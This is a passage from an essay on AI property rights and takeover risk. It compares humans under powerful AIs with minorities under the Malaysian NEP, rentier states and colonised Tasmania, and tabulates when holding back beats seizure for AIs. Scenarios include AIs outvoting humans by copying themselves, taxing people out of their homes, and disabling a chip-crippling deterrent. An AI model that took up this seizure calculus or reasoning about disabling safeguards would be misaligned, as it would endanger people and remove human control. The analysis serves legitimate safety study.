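This protects humans only while governments respond to them. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, compares the future with rentier states, which are funded by oil and have less reason to serve people whose taxes they don't need. It wrongly groups Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens are very poor. The Saudi and Omani governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. Humans who lived on taxes from AIs might be in a similar position, comfortable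 but dependent on rulers they could not replace.

Giving AIs the vote could end human control quickly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and humans become a minority of voters. Malaysian officials took decades to weaken Chinese votes by redrawing constituencies, but AIs might outnumber human voters in a day by copying themselves. They could then tax land heavily enough to force people out of homes that could hold several hundred racks of computers, without openly confiscating anything.

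Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property without a vote, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the gains from dealing with them. The same incentive would protect humans without votes only while AIs gained from dealing with them.

**Ability to leave.** Unlike Chinese Malaysians, humans would have nowhere to go if AIs were powerful everywhere. They could instead threaten to make a seizure harmful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than humans. They note that the system would not have to work every time, since even a moderate chance of success increases the harm AIs would expect from attacking. But it could go off by accident, and AIs that feared it would have a reason to disable it first.

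**Minority size.** The number of AIs will depend on computers rather than births. If eight trillion AIs acted on their own behalf, eight billion humans would be about 0.1 per cent of the total, a minority small enough to overpower easily. But size alone did not decide how safe Chinese minorities were in Southeast Asia. With AIs, the size of the human minority would probably matter less than how much humans still owned and how much damage they could do.

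The NEP moved slowly enough for the government to see how investors reacted and soften its rules, as it did with manufacturing licences from 1975 to 1979. If AIs gained power suddenly, there would be no time for this. Assadi accepts that AIs are more likely to take everything if a very powerful AI society suddenly meets a human one. He compares this with Tasmania, whose people had been isolated for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800. Settlers killed many of them and took the whole island.

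Around 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with several groups of Aboriginal Tasmanians and persuaded most of the survivors to move to Flinders Island, where many died. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. Robinson's negotiations cast doubt on Assadi's view that the Europeans could not have negotiated because the Tasmanians had no central authorities. The Tasmanians seem to have lost their land more because the settlers had no need to keep an agreement than because nobody could make one with them.

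### Seizure and restraint with AIs in the majority's place

The earlier comparison, in which restraint overtook seizure after about 8 years, gives different results for AIs. Suppose total income is 100 and AIs can run human property as well as humans did. If they seize it, they earn the whole 100. If they hold back, they collect only a tenth of human income, and their income grows by 7 per cent a year.

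If humans earn *h*, AIs that hold back start with 100 − 0.9*h*. If seizure reduces growth to *g*, restraint gives the higher yearly income once (1.07 / (1 + *g*))^*t* exceeds 100 / (100 − 0.9*h*). The table shows how many years this takes.

| Human share of income (per cent) | Seizure slows growth by 3 points | By 1 point | By 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58 | 177 | 1,776 |
| 40, as in the original example | 16 | 48 | 477 |
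| 5 | 1.6 | 5 | 49 |

If humans earn 40 and growth slows by 3 points, restraint gives the AIs a higher yearly income after about 16 years, but their total income since the start does not catch up until year 27. If humans earn only 5, restraint gives the higher yearly income in less than two years, because there is so little to take.

The most dangerous period would therefore be when AIs were strong enough to seize property but had earned little of their own. This is an argument for letting AIs acquire wealth early, while humans can still enforce the rules.

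But wealth would also help AIs become strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is serious mainly for AIs of moderate power, which could not yet defeat humans easily but might use their earnings to become able to. They would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, and would base fines on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation itself might do no immediate harm. They argue that such AIs would attack anyway if they had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. That follows from their model, in which both sides attack by default, but it is much less certain in reality.

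The columns of the table reflect the disagreement between Filan and Assadi. If AIs took property only from idle humans and no working AI felt threatened, growth might slow by 0.1 point or not at all. If every AI feared being next, growth might slow by 3 points. Even when humans earn only 5, this difference lengthens the wait from less than two years to about 49.

Damage during the seizure could matter more than slower growth. AIs would be worse off from the first year if the conflict destroyed income equal to more than nine tenths of what humans earned. That threshold is 81 per cent of all income when humans earn 90 per cent of it, but only 4.5 per cent when they earn 5 per cent. A modest ability to damage power stations or chip factories could protect humans who owned little, provided they still had that ability when their share had fallen so low.

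The calculation assumes that AIs act as a single group and care only about income. It also assumes that seizure slows growth permanently, which may be wrong. Lenin retreated from full confiscation within a few years, and Soviet industry regained its prewar output by the late 1920s. If seizure slowed growth by 3 percentage points for only ten years, AIs would end up with about 25 per cent less income than without the slowdown. That loss would outweigh the gain from seizure if humans earned 5, but not if they earned 40.

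Nobody can measure these effects yet, because AIs don't own property. The first useful evidence may come if the law lets AIs hold savings and somebody then takes the savings of an obsolete one. If working AIs responded by investing less or moving their money, Assadi's estimate of the damage would look more realistic. If they did neither, humans would have good reason to doubt that AIs' fear of losing their own property next would protect humans.
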